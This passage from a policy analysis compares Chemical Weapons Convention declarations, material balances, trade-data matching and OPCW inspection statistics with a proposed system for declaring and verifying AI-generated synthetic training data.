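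More than three quarters of Britain's filings in 2025 were for these national totals and came from organisations too small to need a site declaration. The authority deals with about 350 organisations each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 253 organisations filed figures for the totals, 66 declared organic-chemical sites, nine filed under Schedule 2, one under Schedule 1 and none under Schedule 3.

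The workload has also fallen since 1998, when 153 British organisations declared organic-chemical sites and 14 filed under Schedule 3. An authority that monitored AI services could expect its workload to grow, at least for some years.

### How many states file on time

Seventy-six states filed their data for 2023 by the deadline of 30 March 2024, and 26 more filed later in the year. Of these 102 states, 88 had something to declare, and 68 of those filed on time. Ten of the other 20 were more than a month late. Actual punctuality was probably somewhat worse, because the OPCW treats a state's whole submission as on time if any part of it, such as the Schedule 2 forms, arrived before the deadline.

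The number of late states peaked at 48 for the 2003 data, fell to eight for 2018, and rose to 28 for the 2019 data, which were due early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In the latest round, 72 states filed their 2025 data by 31 March 2026, compared with 76 a year earlier, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait filed its 2024 data on 30 March 2026, 364 days late.

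Forecasts are more often on time. Of the 39 states that declared planned Schedule 2 and 3 activity for 2025, 37 met the deadline, perhaps because far fewer states have to file forecasts and most of those have large chemical industries and established authorities. According to the OPCW handbook, many five-day notices arrive late, and the Secretariat often learns of a change only from the next year's declaration or during an inspection.

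A missing declaration is hard to interpret, because a state with nothing to declare does not have to confirm this each year, though some do. In 2024 the Secretariat had to contact eight states that had declared activities the year before and then filed nothing. A missing form for an individual site is also ambiguous, since the plant may have dropped below the threshold or someone may have forgotten to file.

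Tanzman and Kellman warn that if many states file late or inaccurately, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise". An AI agreement could avoid some of this noise by requiring every registered operator to file a declaration, even if the amount to report is zero.

### A draft generation declaration

The table shows what a one-page AI form might look like for an invented company. The ranges mostly go up by a factor of ten, like the upper ranges for Schedule 3.

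| Field | Invented entry | Does the provider know the answer? | What could it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Company A, three data centres | Yes | Very little |
| Model | A-7, on sale; A-8, unreleased | Yes | That A-8 exists |
| Tokens generated | A-7: 1 to 10 quadrillion; A-8: 1 to 10 trillion | Yes, from usage records | Market share, if exact |
| Tokens used for training | A-7: 10 to 100 billion; A-8: 100 billion to 1 trillion | Partly; it may need new records | Training methods |
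| Purpose | Customers, own staff, own training, or bulk supply to another developer | Only up to the point of delivery | Little, if coded |
| Large recipients | Every customer above 1 trillion tokens | The account holder, but perhaps not the final user | Customers' business |
| Anticipated runs | A-8, July to September, 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens | Only for large planned jobs | Research plans |

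**Provider and model.** The company that runs the model should file, even if another company developed it. The chemical rules likewise apply to the plant, not to whoever invented the chemical. This matters most for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of an open model doesn't know how much text other people generate with it, but whoever operates the servers can count it.

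Unreleased models are more sensitive because declaring them would reveal that they exist. They still have to be declared, since a company's best teacher model may well be unreleased. The company could list them under code names and give the National Authority the key to the code names.

Operators that bill by the token have a count of the tokens they generate, and those that do not could add a counter. Reporting the total as a range would protect information about market share fairly well, but it would hide a set the size of the Claude collection even more thoroughly than rounding to three figures does. The total could still determine which operators are open to inspection, as the 200-tonne boundary does for chemicals.

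**Tokens used for training** is the most important field and the hardest to define. Wording it as "share kept for training" would leave out a great deal. When a developer trains a model by trial and error, the model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. The developer can then delete the attempts, so it has kept none of the text it used for training.

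Some chemicals form and are used up within a single manufacturing sequence, without the company ever separating them out. The OPCW counts them as production if they are stable enough that the company could have separated them. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the company may calculate the amount if it has not measured it directly. An AI declaration could likewise count all text that a model generates for training, including attempts that the developer discards.

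A provider probably knows this figure for jobs it set up to produce training data, but it may not know it for ordinary service. Suppose it stores customers' answers in March, with their permission, and decides in October to train on them. The entry "customers" was correct in March but is now wrong. The treaty requires a new notice when a Schedule 3 producer changes the planned purpose of its production, and an AI form would need a similar rule for text that already exists.

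Companies may object that the figure is a trade secret. Some publish it anyway, as Microsoft did for Phi-4 and DeepSeek did for the smaller models it trained on R1's output, but a company with an unusual training method has a reason not to. Ranges help here too, because a rival who reads "100 billion to 1 trillion" learns that the company relies on synthetic data, which the rival has probably guessed, but not how the company selects it.

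**Purpose.** The draft's four codes are limited in the same way as the three chemical ones. They separate the provider's own training from its sales, but they don't show what a customer does after delivery. Requiring providers to report that would mostly produce guesses. The Schedule 2 wording, "if known", would at least require a provider to report a customer that had told it about its training plans.

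**Large recipients.** The provider knows who pays, but the payer may be a reseller or have given a false name. Rules that make cloud companies verify their customers' identities could supply some of the missing information. The entry shows which companies depend on the provider and how heavily they use it, the kind of information chemical companies guard most closely.

Britain's arrangement for national totals looks like the best model. The National Authority would receive the names of large recipients, so it could notice if one company was a large customer of several providers. The international agency would receive only the number of large recipients and their combined total. Ordinary users would not appear on the form, but a weakness is that people who split their requests among thousands of accounts would not appear either.

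Companies would probably resist declaring anticipated runs more than any other field, since it reveals what they intend to build. The chemical forecasts show how to limit what they disclose. A Schedule 2 site gives the period in which it expects to work with a chemical, preferably to within three months, and need not list each production campaign. An AI company could similarly give a quarter, a model and a range.

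Timing is a bigger problem. A chemical company usually knows in November roughly what it will make the following year, because it has orders and a plant of fixed size. A research team may think of a data set on Monday and have it by Tuesday. A five-day notice period would be nearly 500 times as long as the 15-minute job in the Google example. Only the very largest runs could reasonably need advance notice.

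The yearly report on past activity would also come too late. An agency might not learn of a data set from January 2025 until the end of March 2026, almost 15 months later, when the developer might have trained and replaced several models. Quarterly filing with a 30-day deadline would shorten the longest delay to about four months. That seems feasible because most of the figures would come from databases rather than a plant manager's records.

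### Disclosure duties that exist or were tried

Several governments have written rules about what developers must disclose, and none of them requires a figure for synthetic data.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest, obliging companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duty since August 2026.

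In the template's section on synthetic data, a developer must state whether it created such data to train the model, or had someone else do so, and which kinds, such as text or images. It must also name any models on the market that generated the data. This is close to the "model" field of a generation declaration, but here the developer training on the data reports it.

The template does not require developers to report the volume of synthetic data. They must report the total size of their training data, but for text they only choose one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. A developer with a 5-trillion-token training set could increase the synthetic part from 1 billion tokens to 1 trillion without changing any entry.

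The EU also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including the number of data points, and to give it to the AI Office on request. This division between a public summary and a confidential file resembles the chemical system. A figure for synthetic data would be easier to add to the confidential file, because competitors would not see it.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data on their websites. They must give the number of data points, which can be a general range, and state whether they used synthetic data in development. They may explain why they needed synthetic data, but the law does not require this or a separate count. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. A public duty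 to report volumes could meet at least as much resistance.

The proposed American federal rule had a timetable much better suited to AI. In September 2024 BIS, the bureau that also collects American companies' chemical declarations, proposed that developers report every quarter on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and on very large computing clusters. They would have had to include activities planned for the next six months and answer questions about security, ownership of the models' parameters and the results of safety tests. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. It would not have required developers to report volumes of synthetic data either.

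These rules deal mainly with developers that train models, so adding a volume field to any of them would still miss a company that only generates and sells data, as in the algebra example. Such a company has no training run of its own to report. The chemical treaty puts the duty on the producer, and a generation declaration would have to do the same.

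## Comparing declared totals: chemical balances and copyable text

A chemical company can put a false number on its declaration, but other records may contradict it. Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy matter, so a tonne that a plant has made must be somewhere: in a tank, in a product, in a customer's warehouse or in the waste. Over any period, the figures for one chemical at one site should satisfy this equation:

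opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + losses + closing stock

In what inspectors call a material balance, purchases include imports and sales include exports. Consumption means that the plant has turned the chemical into another compound, so the balance treats the chemical as gone even though its atoms are still there.

### A plant that is five tonnes short

An invented plant makes thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor on Schedule 2. It uses some of it on site and sells the rest.

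| In | Tonnes | Out | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 12 | Used on site | 35 |
| Made during the year | 60 | Sold to domestic customers | 14 |
| Imported | 8 | Exported | 16 |
| | | Lost in waste | 1 |
| Total | 80 | Total | 66 |

The tanks should therefore hold 14 tonnes on 31 December. If inspectors find only 9, 5 tonnes are missing, five times the amount at which a site must declare thiodiglycol.

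The gauge may be wrong, a clerk may have filed a December delivery under January, or the plant may have lost more in waste than it recorded. Or a manager may have sent 5 tonnes to a weapons programme. To hide that, the manager could report making 55 tonnes instead of 60. But the plant would then have bought too much raw material for 55 tonnes, so the manager would have to change the purchase figures too, and the supplier has its own copy of the invoices.

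Inspectors look for this kind of inconsistency. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Authority, lists the documents inspectors most often request at Schedule 2 sites, including production records for the last three calendar years, sales invoices and credit notes, raw material purchases, dispatch records and waste records. It also lists downtime and maintenance records, since a plant that reports no production in March should be able to show why it stood idle. India's NACWC likewise tells companies that inspectors use sales, purchase and consumption records to make a material balance.

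The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for Schedule 2 chemicals require inspectors to check that quantities match the declarations. Inspectors must also confirm "non-diversion", meaning that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a prohibited activity. The treaty gives them access to records for both checks.

For Schedule 1 chemicals, where small amounts matter, the inspectors' report form is laid out as a balance. OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) provides paired columns for the declared and verified figures, covering what the facility produced, received, supplied, consumed and had left at the end of the year. Inspectors also weigh containers, subtract the containers' empty weight and compare the result with the facility's books.

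If a site lacks or withholds the records for a balance, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty". UKNA warns companies that this suggests to every other member that the country is not complying. A British company that fails to keep adequate records can also face prosecution.

Balances become less sensitive as plants get larger. A 1 per cent error in the invented plant's 80 tonnes is 0.8 tonnes, so the missing 5 tonnes would be noticeable. The same percentage error at a plant making 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine is 50 tonnes, more than the 30 tonnes at which a site must declare that chemical.

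At an OCPF, the kind of site that an AI data centre most resembles, inspectors check only the previous year's total production and do not make a balance. Even a faithful copy of the chemical system would therefore not include a balance for data centres.

### When two governments declare the same shipment

A site's balance does not track a chemical after it leaves the site. For international trade, the treaty has a second check. The exporting and importing states each declare how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical passed between them during the year, and the OPCW compares the two figures. It counts a transfer discrepancy if they differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical. If an exporter reports 100 tonnes of triethanolamine and the importer reports 75, the OPCW counts no discrepancy, because the 25-tonne difference is below the threshold.

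Even with this allowance, the declarations for most of the larger transfers do not match. OPCW (2025) reported that states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members for 2023. Of these, 807 exceeded the declaration threshold, and 567 of those (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. Eighty-nine states were involved.

Most of the known causes are innocent. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on the treaty's trade rules by two OPCW officials, list six:

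- Some national laws do not let the authorities collect the data.
- Traders, companies and customs officers may not know the rules.
- States treat mixtures differently.
- They have understood "import" and "export" differently.
- A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two states report it in different years.
- Officials make clerical errors or confuse units of weight.

The OPCW's declarations handbook shows how easily declared totals can fail to match. Dimethyl phosphite and diethyl phosphite are both on Schedule 3, and an official who confuses them creates two discrepancies, one for each chemical. Customs services use the same international code for triethanolamine and its unscheduled salts. The country code SWZ can be mistaken for Switzerland's but stands for Swaziland. A figure written as 5,001 tonnes means about five thousand in some countries and about five in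 others. A trader and its customer may also both report the same import, so that it is counted twice.

The confusion over "import" lasted more than a decade after the treaty took effect. Suppose a German company makes a chemical, a Swiss trader stores it in Belgium and sends the invoice, and a ship carries it from there to Australia via Singapore. Australia could plausibly name any of the other four countries as the source. The member states agreed on an answer in OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008), which define an import as the physical movement of a chemical into a state's territory from another state, excluding transit. The importer names the country of dispatch, here Belgium, and the exporter names the intended destination.

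The guidelines are voluntary. Fifteen years later, seven in ten of the larger transfers still did not match, although the definition was only one of the six causes of these mismatches.

Because innocent discrepancies are so common, a single one is weak evidence of diversion. If every diverted shipment produced a discrepancy and 70 per cent of honest shipments did too, finding one would multiply the odds of diversion by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Odds of one in a thousand would rise to about one in 700.

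A discrepancy that remains after follow-up is stronger evidence, but the follow-up is slow. The OPCW writes to both states, and each sees only the discrepancies that involve it. The OPCW's handbook then suggests up to eight steps. The state first checks its own declaration, and later steps include checking customs data, asking the companies to look again and talking to the other government. Some governments are legally barred from sharing trade data with each other, although they can ask their own companies to contact the trading partner. If a discrepancy arises because a shipment left in one year and arrived in the next, this can be recognised only when the second year's figures arrive.

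Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match far better. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both governments had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. This is probably because both must give notice at least 30 days before each shipment, so neither is reconstructing a year's trade from customs records. The small number of transfers also helps.

### Promises about what happens after delivery

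Matching declarations can show that a shipment arrived, but not what the buyer did with it. The treaty partly addresses this by limiting who may buy. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Since April 2000, the treaty has also barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it, apart from some dilute products and consumer goods.

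Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to states outside the Convention, but the exporting government must first obtain an end-use certificate. The form in the OPCW's handbook lists the chemical, the quantity, the uses and the end users. Each end user signs a promise not to export, resell or otherwise pass on the chemical. The recipient's government separately certifies that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and that nobody will re-transfer it. Seven members declared such exports for 2023, covering four chemicals and three outside states.

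A buyer can break such a promise, but it can't use the same chemical it resells. A factory that resells 50 tonnes of triethanolamine has 50 tonnes less for making shampoo, so it must buy more or make less shampoo, and either change may show up in its accounts.

An AI provider could ask large customers for a similar certificate, promising not to train models on its output or pass it on. That would give customers clear rules and make them liable for breaking them. But a customer who broke the promise would still have all the text it had received, because copying or training on text does not use it up.

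### What copying does to the balance

Suppose a company generates 32 billion tokens, the estimated amount that three Chinese developers collected from Claude. It trains its own model on the data set, sells the set to another developer and keeps the files. On a chemical form, it would report 32 billion tokens produced, 32 billion consumed, 32 billion sold and 32 billion in closing stock. The last three figures would add up to 96 billion, three times the amount produced, even though every figure was true.

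The balance also fails to detect secret copying, which matters more. The thiodiglycol plant's missing 5 tonnes were noticeable because the tanks held less than they should. If an employee copies the data set for a secret project, the original is still 32 billion tokens long, so an inspector who counted every file would find exactly what the company had declared.

Losses of data are no easier to check. A company that has deleted a data set can show inspectors an empty folder but cannot easily prove that it has no backup. By contrast, a chemical plant that claims to have destroyed 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol should have disposal records, and usually a contractor who can confirm them.

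Copying also breaks the link between quantity and danger. A weapons programme that wants ten times as much mustard gas needs roughly ten times as much precursor, but ten developers can each train a model on the same 32 billion tokens. Declared production would stay at 32 billion tokens however many models they trained, so the declared figure puts no upper limit on how much training the text can support.

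Production is the one entry that still has a physical limit, because generating text takes computing capacity. Storing and moving the text takes very little. A token of English text averages about four characters, and each character normally takes up one byte:

32 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 128 billion bytes, or 128 gigabytes

This fits on a portable drive and takes about 17 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Phi-4's 400 billion synthetic tokens would come to about 1.6 terabytes, which also fits on a portable drive. The thousand reasoning traces behind *s1*, at an assumed 5 million tokens, come to 20 megabytes, small enough to email. By comparison, the inspection threshold for thiodiglycol is 10 tonnes, which fills about forty steel drums.

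National totals for trade would be less accurate too, because customs officers do not see data cross a border. A Brazilian company might buy output that an American provider generates on servers in Ireland, and store it in a rented data centre in Singapore. The 2008 definition of "import" counts only physical movement, so this would be trade between Ireland and Singapore, and neither Brazil nor the United States would have anything to declare. It would probably be better to assign each transfer to the countries where the provider and the customer are registered. The chemical definition came eleven years after the first declarations, but governments would need to agree on this rule before declarations begin.

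### What provider and customer could still show

Although the balance fails, matching declarations could still be of some use. A provider and a large customer could each report how much output the provider delivered, as two governments report the same chemical shipment. Matching would be easier in some ways than it is for chemicals, because delivery takes seconds, leaving hardly any output in transit at the year end, and both companies can work from the same invoice. They would have to agree on a unit, since different developers' models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, but they could use the provider's billing count.

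If only 2 per cent of honest pairs showed a discrepancy, the earlier calculation would give a factor of 50 instead of 1.4, so a mismatch would be much stronger evidence than it is for chemicals. Providers that understated their sales and customers that concealed large purchases would risk being contradicted by each other's declarations. This incentive to report accurately may be more valuable than the discrepancies that the comparison reveals.

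Sales of finished data sets could follow the Schedule 1 procedure, with both sides giving notice of each transaction. Each sale is a distinct event with a contract, and there would be far fewer sales than chat service answers. A 30-day notice period would delay an ordinary business deal, so a few days might be more realistic.

None of this would have exposed the developers in the Claude case, because each of their accounts was too small to appear as a large recipient. If the developers had also declared nothing, the two sides' figures would have matched. Chemical declarations have the same problem, because a shipment that neither government declares produces no discrepancy.

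A company that generates data for its own use has no trading partner whose declaration can be checked against its own. A reseller has trading partners, but it can keep a copy of every answer it passes on to customers, and its declared purchases and sales will still match.

One part of the balance does survive copying, as an inequality. A developer cannot train on more distinct synthetic text than it has generated or obtained from others:

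distinct synthetic tokens used ≤ tokens generated + tokens received

Both terms on the right must include earlier years and free downloads. Suppose a developer has declared 10 billion tokens generated and 5 billion received, and inspectors find 32 billion tokens of synthetic text in its training set, counting repeated passages once. At least 17 billion of those tokens must have come from undeclared sources.

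This test is weaker than a balance. It requires inspectors to see the whole training set and to recognise which text a model wrote, which is itself difficult. It also detects only use above the declared total. A developer that declares 100 billion tokens and trains on 32 billion passes, even if it has given copies of all 100 billion to someone else.

### Records that travel with a data set

If counting cannot show where a data set has gone, an agreement could require every lawful copy to carry a provenance record proving where the copy came from.

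The provider computes a fingerprint of the data set, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. It then writes a record listing the fingerprint, the model that generated the text, the date, the number of tokens and the permitted uses. It signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the provider signed the record and that neither the record nor the data has changed since. At each sale, the seller could add a signed entry naming the buyer, which would create a chain of custody.

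An inspector visiting a developer could then ask for the record for each synthetic data set and compare it with the provider's generation declaration. If a provider had signed records for 50 billion tokens of training data but declared only 10 billion, the two figures would conflict. Each new holder of the data would also receive the terms of an end-use certificate in the record, whereas a chemical certificate stays in a government file.

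Most of the technical parts already exist, though they were designed for other purposes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, maintains a standard for signed records of the origin of pictures, videos and other files. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a common set of fields for describing data sets. The fields cover where the data came from, how it was produced and what uses its licence allows. In 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop this work into an open standard.

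In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a tool for signing AI models, and the same technique works for any collection of files. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations to sign the data they use for AI and log changes in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.

These standards and recommendations are voluntary, and neither the European nor the Californian disclosure rules in force in 2026 require a signed record that stays with the data.

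The existing tools also rely on the holder of the data wanting to keep the record. A bank that buys a data set wants to know that nobody has tampered with it and that the licence covers its plans, so it has reason to keep the record and check it. A developer that wants to hide the origin of its training data can copy the text without the record and claim that its own staff or an unrestricted model wrote the answers. The signature on the original copy is still valid, but the inspector never sees that copy.

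Matching fingerprints would catch only a careless developer. If an agency kept a register of the fingerprints of declared data sets, an inspector could look up an exact copy even without its record. But changing one comma would give the file a new fingerprint. Fingerprints of individual passages would be harder to defeat, though a developer could have another model reword every passage. Marks inside the text are an attempt to solve this problem.

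A signature also proves only who made a statement, not whether it is true. A provider could sign a record that gives the wrong model or half the real number of tokens. The record would then match a declaration with the same error, and an inspector would need evidence from the data centre to find it.

An agreement could respond by making it an offence to use synthetic data without a provenance record in a declared training run. This would help with honest developers and with large companies that have a lot to lose. The rule would be hard to extend to all training data, because most text on the web has no provenance record and some of it is now unlabelled AI output. A developer could always claim that an unlabelled passage came from the web.

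A chemical smuggler can also throw away an end-use certificate and repaint the drums, but the plant that supplied them will have less in its tanks than its accounts show, and an inspector may find the shortfall there. Copying a data set removes nothing from its source, so once the record is gone, the inspector has to rely on the text itself or on evidence from the computers that generated it.

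## How routine chemical industry inspections work and what they find

The OPCW checks a plant's declared figures by sending inspectors to it. In 2024 they carried out 200 inspections, and 5,072 sites were open to inspection. At nearly three quarters of the sites they visited, inspections were normally limited to 24 hours and the authorities had five days' notice.

### Who gets a visit

Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets an initial inspection, normally within a year of first declaring. Inspectors use it to judge the site's risk. Under the treaty text reproduced by FAS, they must consider how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site usually stores, how much it could make, and how easily someone could convert it to make toxic chemicals and fill containers with them. The Technical Secretariat then decides how often to return, and it must choose unpredictable dates. Inspectors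 visit British Schedule 2 sites every three or four years on average, according to UKNA.

Software instead chooses which Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to inspect through a weighted lottery. The weights reflect geographical spread and what the Secretariat knows about each site. Some sites fall into more than one category, and a visit under any of them counts as an inspection of the whole site, so the lottery should draw that site less often afterwards.

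The treaty also limits how many of these visits one country can receive in a year. For a country with *n* declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, the limit is:

maximum visits = 3 + 0.05 × *n*, or 20 if that is lower

The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and then stops growing.

| Declared sites in the country | Maximum visits a year | Visits per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 |
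| 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1 |

The United States, with about 525 declared plants outside the Schedules in 2006, was well above 340. The limit can also matter in smaller countries. In 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 69 British organisations declared organic-chemical production and one filed under Schedule 3. If each had one site, the formula gives 6.5, so Britain could receive at most six visits, which is how many it received. In 2025 it received three.

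This rule spares countries with large chemical industries a heavy burden, but it also makes their plants the least likely to be inspected. An AI agreement would have good reason not to copy it, because a few countries hold most of the world's AI computing power. Under the formula, a country with 50 declared data centres could receive only five visits a year. Without the limit, an agency making 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does, could visit each of the 50 four times.

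### From the notice to the final report

Suppose the hypothetical plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine a year is in Britain and is drawn by lottery for inspection. The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice, so if it gives notice at 9 a.m. on a Wednesday, inspectors can arrive from 9 a.m. the following Monday.

UKNA telephones the company at once and assembles an escort, usually two of its own officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. British officials meet the inspection team, normally two to four people, at the airport. They read the mandate signed by the OPCW's Director-General and check the team's equipment against an approved list.

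Inspectors at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF check that the site's activities match its declaration and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, especially their production. At a Schedule 2 site, they also check for diversion.

Inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant because declarations do not describe manufacturing processes, so the company starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the site's history, layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors may then tour the site before they agree on a plan for the day.

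Inspectors usually ask to see the declared plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment areas, disused buildings, first aid rooms and fire stations. UKNA advises companies to expect questions about medicines and special safety equipment, presumably because an ordinary chemical plant has no obvious need for nerve agent antidotes. Inspectors may watch staff take stock or draw samples, but they do not operate any machinery.

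Inspectors spend the rest of the visit reviewing records. At the triethanolamine plant, they would review the previous year's records and any made since, rather than the three years of records they would review at a Schedule 2 site.

The treaty gives inspectors stronger rights at Schedule 2 sites, as well as more time:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 and OCPF |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | Initial visit to each, then by risk | Weighted lottery |
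| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Records | The site must provide them as appropriate | By agreement |
| Other parts of the site | The site must give access, within limits | By agreement |
| Standing agreement on procedures | Normal | Only if the state asks for one |

Access to records "by agreement" is probably stronger in practice than the wording suggests. A British company that refused to show its records could face prosecution, and the refusal would appear in a report to the OPCW. But a government would still have more legal room to obstruct an inspection at a Schedule 3 site than at a Schedule 2 site.

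Sampling is the only part of the visit that does not depend on what the company says or writes down. Site staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. The inspection team, usually with two extra members, then tests them for listed chemicals in a laboratory on or near the site. If the result is unclear at a Schedule 3 site, an outside laboratory can analyse the sample only with the inspected state's agreement.

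Under the treaty, sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites and "may be undertaken" at Schedule 3 sites. In 2024 the OPCW made 42 Schedule 2 inspections but used sampling in only six inspections of any kind. It had used sampling in 11 inspections in 2015 and in none in 2021 or 2022. In nearly all inspections, therefore, inspectors based their finding that a site had no Schedule 1 chemicals on what they saw, read and heard. Sampling needs extra staff, equipment and about 20 square metres of laboratory space, which helps explain why it is rare.

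**Managed access** lets a company protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The company can cover equipment, log off computers or let only some inspectors into a sensitive area. It can also let the inspectors pick a filing cabinet at random, and then redact unrelated details from the papers inside. UKNA warns companies to use these measures sparingly, since a site that uses them routinely will look as if it has something to hide.

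The team writes a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company and the UK National Authority read the draft and can propose changes, for instance to remove business information. The Authority also checks that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents without permission. A final report usually follows within two weeks, after the team leader has discussed the findings with supervisors in The Hague.

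### What 200 visits found

The 2024 figures come from the OPCW, and those for 2025 from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Category | Inspectable sites, end of 2024 | Visits in 2024 | Visits as a share of sites | Inspector days per visit, 2024 | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 20.8 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18.0 | 49 |
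| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 9.8 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 8.3 | 130 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 11.1 | 200 |

OCPFs received most of the inspections because there are so many of them, but a Schedule 2 site was about six times as likely as an OCPF to be inspected. Inspecting every OCPF once a year, at 8.3 inspector days each, would take about 37,000 inspector days, while the OPCW used 2,223 for all its industry inspections in 2024.

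Inspectors can record three kinds of problem, the mildest of which is a request to "gather further information", usually about a wrong address, a new owner, a miscounted plant or the wrong product code. In 2024, 108 of the 200 inspections led to a recommendation that the state provide fuller information in its declarations. So after 27 years of practice, more than half of the declarations inspectors checked on site were still incomplete or wrong in some way.

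An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. It might mean that a company left out a plant or a listed chemical, or that its production figure was far off. The state then has to correct the declaration. Eleven inspections resulted in such issues.

No inspection recorded an "uncertainty", which means that inspectors lacked necessary records or access. The OPCW also found that three of the OCPFs it visited were open to inspection only because of errors in their declarations. These inspections will not reveal plants wrongly left off the list, because the lottery draws only from the list.

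The 108 requests may be the most useful of these results for a generation declaration. Inspectors at an OCPF check quantities that companies have weighed and sold for decades, and still find mistakes about basic facts. Operators that had just begun to sort their output into "customer service" and "training" would probably make many more. An agency would need to visit them in the early years just to find out whether they all understood the form the same way.

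### What a 3 per cent chance means

An OCPF's average chance of a visit in 2024 was 137 ÷ 4,441, or 3.1 per cent. At that rate a site would wait 32 years on average. If each year's draw were random and independent of the others, the chance of at least one visit in ten years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.031)<sup>10</sup> = about 27 per cent

In practice, a plant's chance of inspection varies by country, as the limit on visits shows, and selection tends to favour sites that inspectors have not yet seen. A manager whose plant has just been inspected can therefore expect a long wait before the next visit.

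Inspectors can also miss a violation because of when they visit. If someone used an OCPF for one month to make a prohibited chemical, the chance of an inspection that month would be about one in 390, and five days' notice might be enough to stop work and move the product. Inspectors who came later could still find traces in pipes or waste, but only if they took samples. They could also notice a gap in the production records, unless someone had falsified them.

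A year of clean inspections is better evidence against widespread cheating than against a few violators. Even if inspectors recognised every violation at the sites they visited, 137 random visits to the 4,441 OCPFs would have only a 3 per cent chance of catching a lone violator. The chance of catching at least one would be 27 per cent if there were ten violators and 96 per cent if there were a hundred.

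Clean results from sparse inspections are good evidence against widespread cheating but very poor evidence against a single hidden programme. If one "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) were used to violate the convention, inspectors would still report a clean year 97 per cent of the time. A clean year should therefore barely change the mind of a government that suspects a neighbour of using one such plant.

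The same arithmetic would apply to AI. Inspecting thousands of small operators by lottery could show whether they were broadly counting their tokens correctly. It would do little to catch one company that used its strongest model to write a secret training set, which is the case that matters most. But few companies have the strongest models, so an agency could treat them like Schedule 2 sites, visiting each one regularly at a frequency based on risk, and use the lottery for everyone else.

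### Whether sparse inspections deter anyone

UKNA says routine inspections are meant to build confidence that states are keeping their obligations and to deter anyone thinking of breaking the treaty. The OPCW makes a stronger claim, stating in 2026 that its verification activities "ensure that scheduled chemicals are used exclusively for purposes not prohibited". Ten visits among 374 Schedule 3 sites cannot ensure that, even with the trade figures the Secretariat also monitors.

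The low odds of inspection also weaken the claim about deterrence, though that claim is more modest and easier to defend. Suppose a company would gain $1 million from a violation and has a 3.1 per cent chance of a visit in the year. If a visit were certain to expose the violation, the company would have to expect a loss of more than $32 million if caught for the risk to outweigh the gain. If a visit had only an even chance of exposing it, the loss would have to be twice as large.

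The loss probably would be that large for most chemical companies. Helping to make a chemical weapon could send the managers to prison and end the business, while the extra income from one customer is small. The chance of being inspected also grows over time. At the 2024 rate, a programme that used the same OCPF for 18 years, as long as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme ran, would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one inspection.

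A government that runs its own weapons programme is harder to deter. It can leave a site off its declaration or supply false records for the whole site, and it controls the National Authority that escorts the inspectors. It may also expect allies to protect it from punishment, as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

Syria's original declaration was incomplete. Syria amended it 20 times after questions from a special team of OPCW experts, separate from routine industry inspections. The amendments added a weapons production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. Selecting from declared industrial sites could not have led inspectors to any of these. Critics of routine inspection can fairly argue that it puts most of its effort where a determined state is least likely to cheat.

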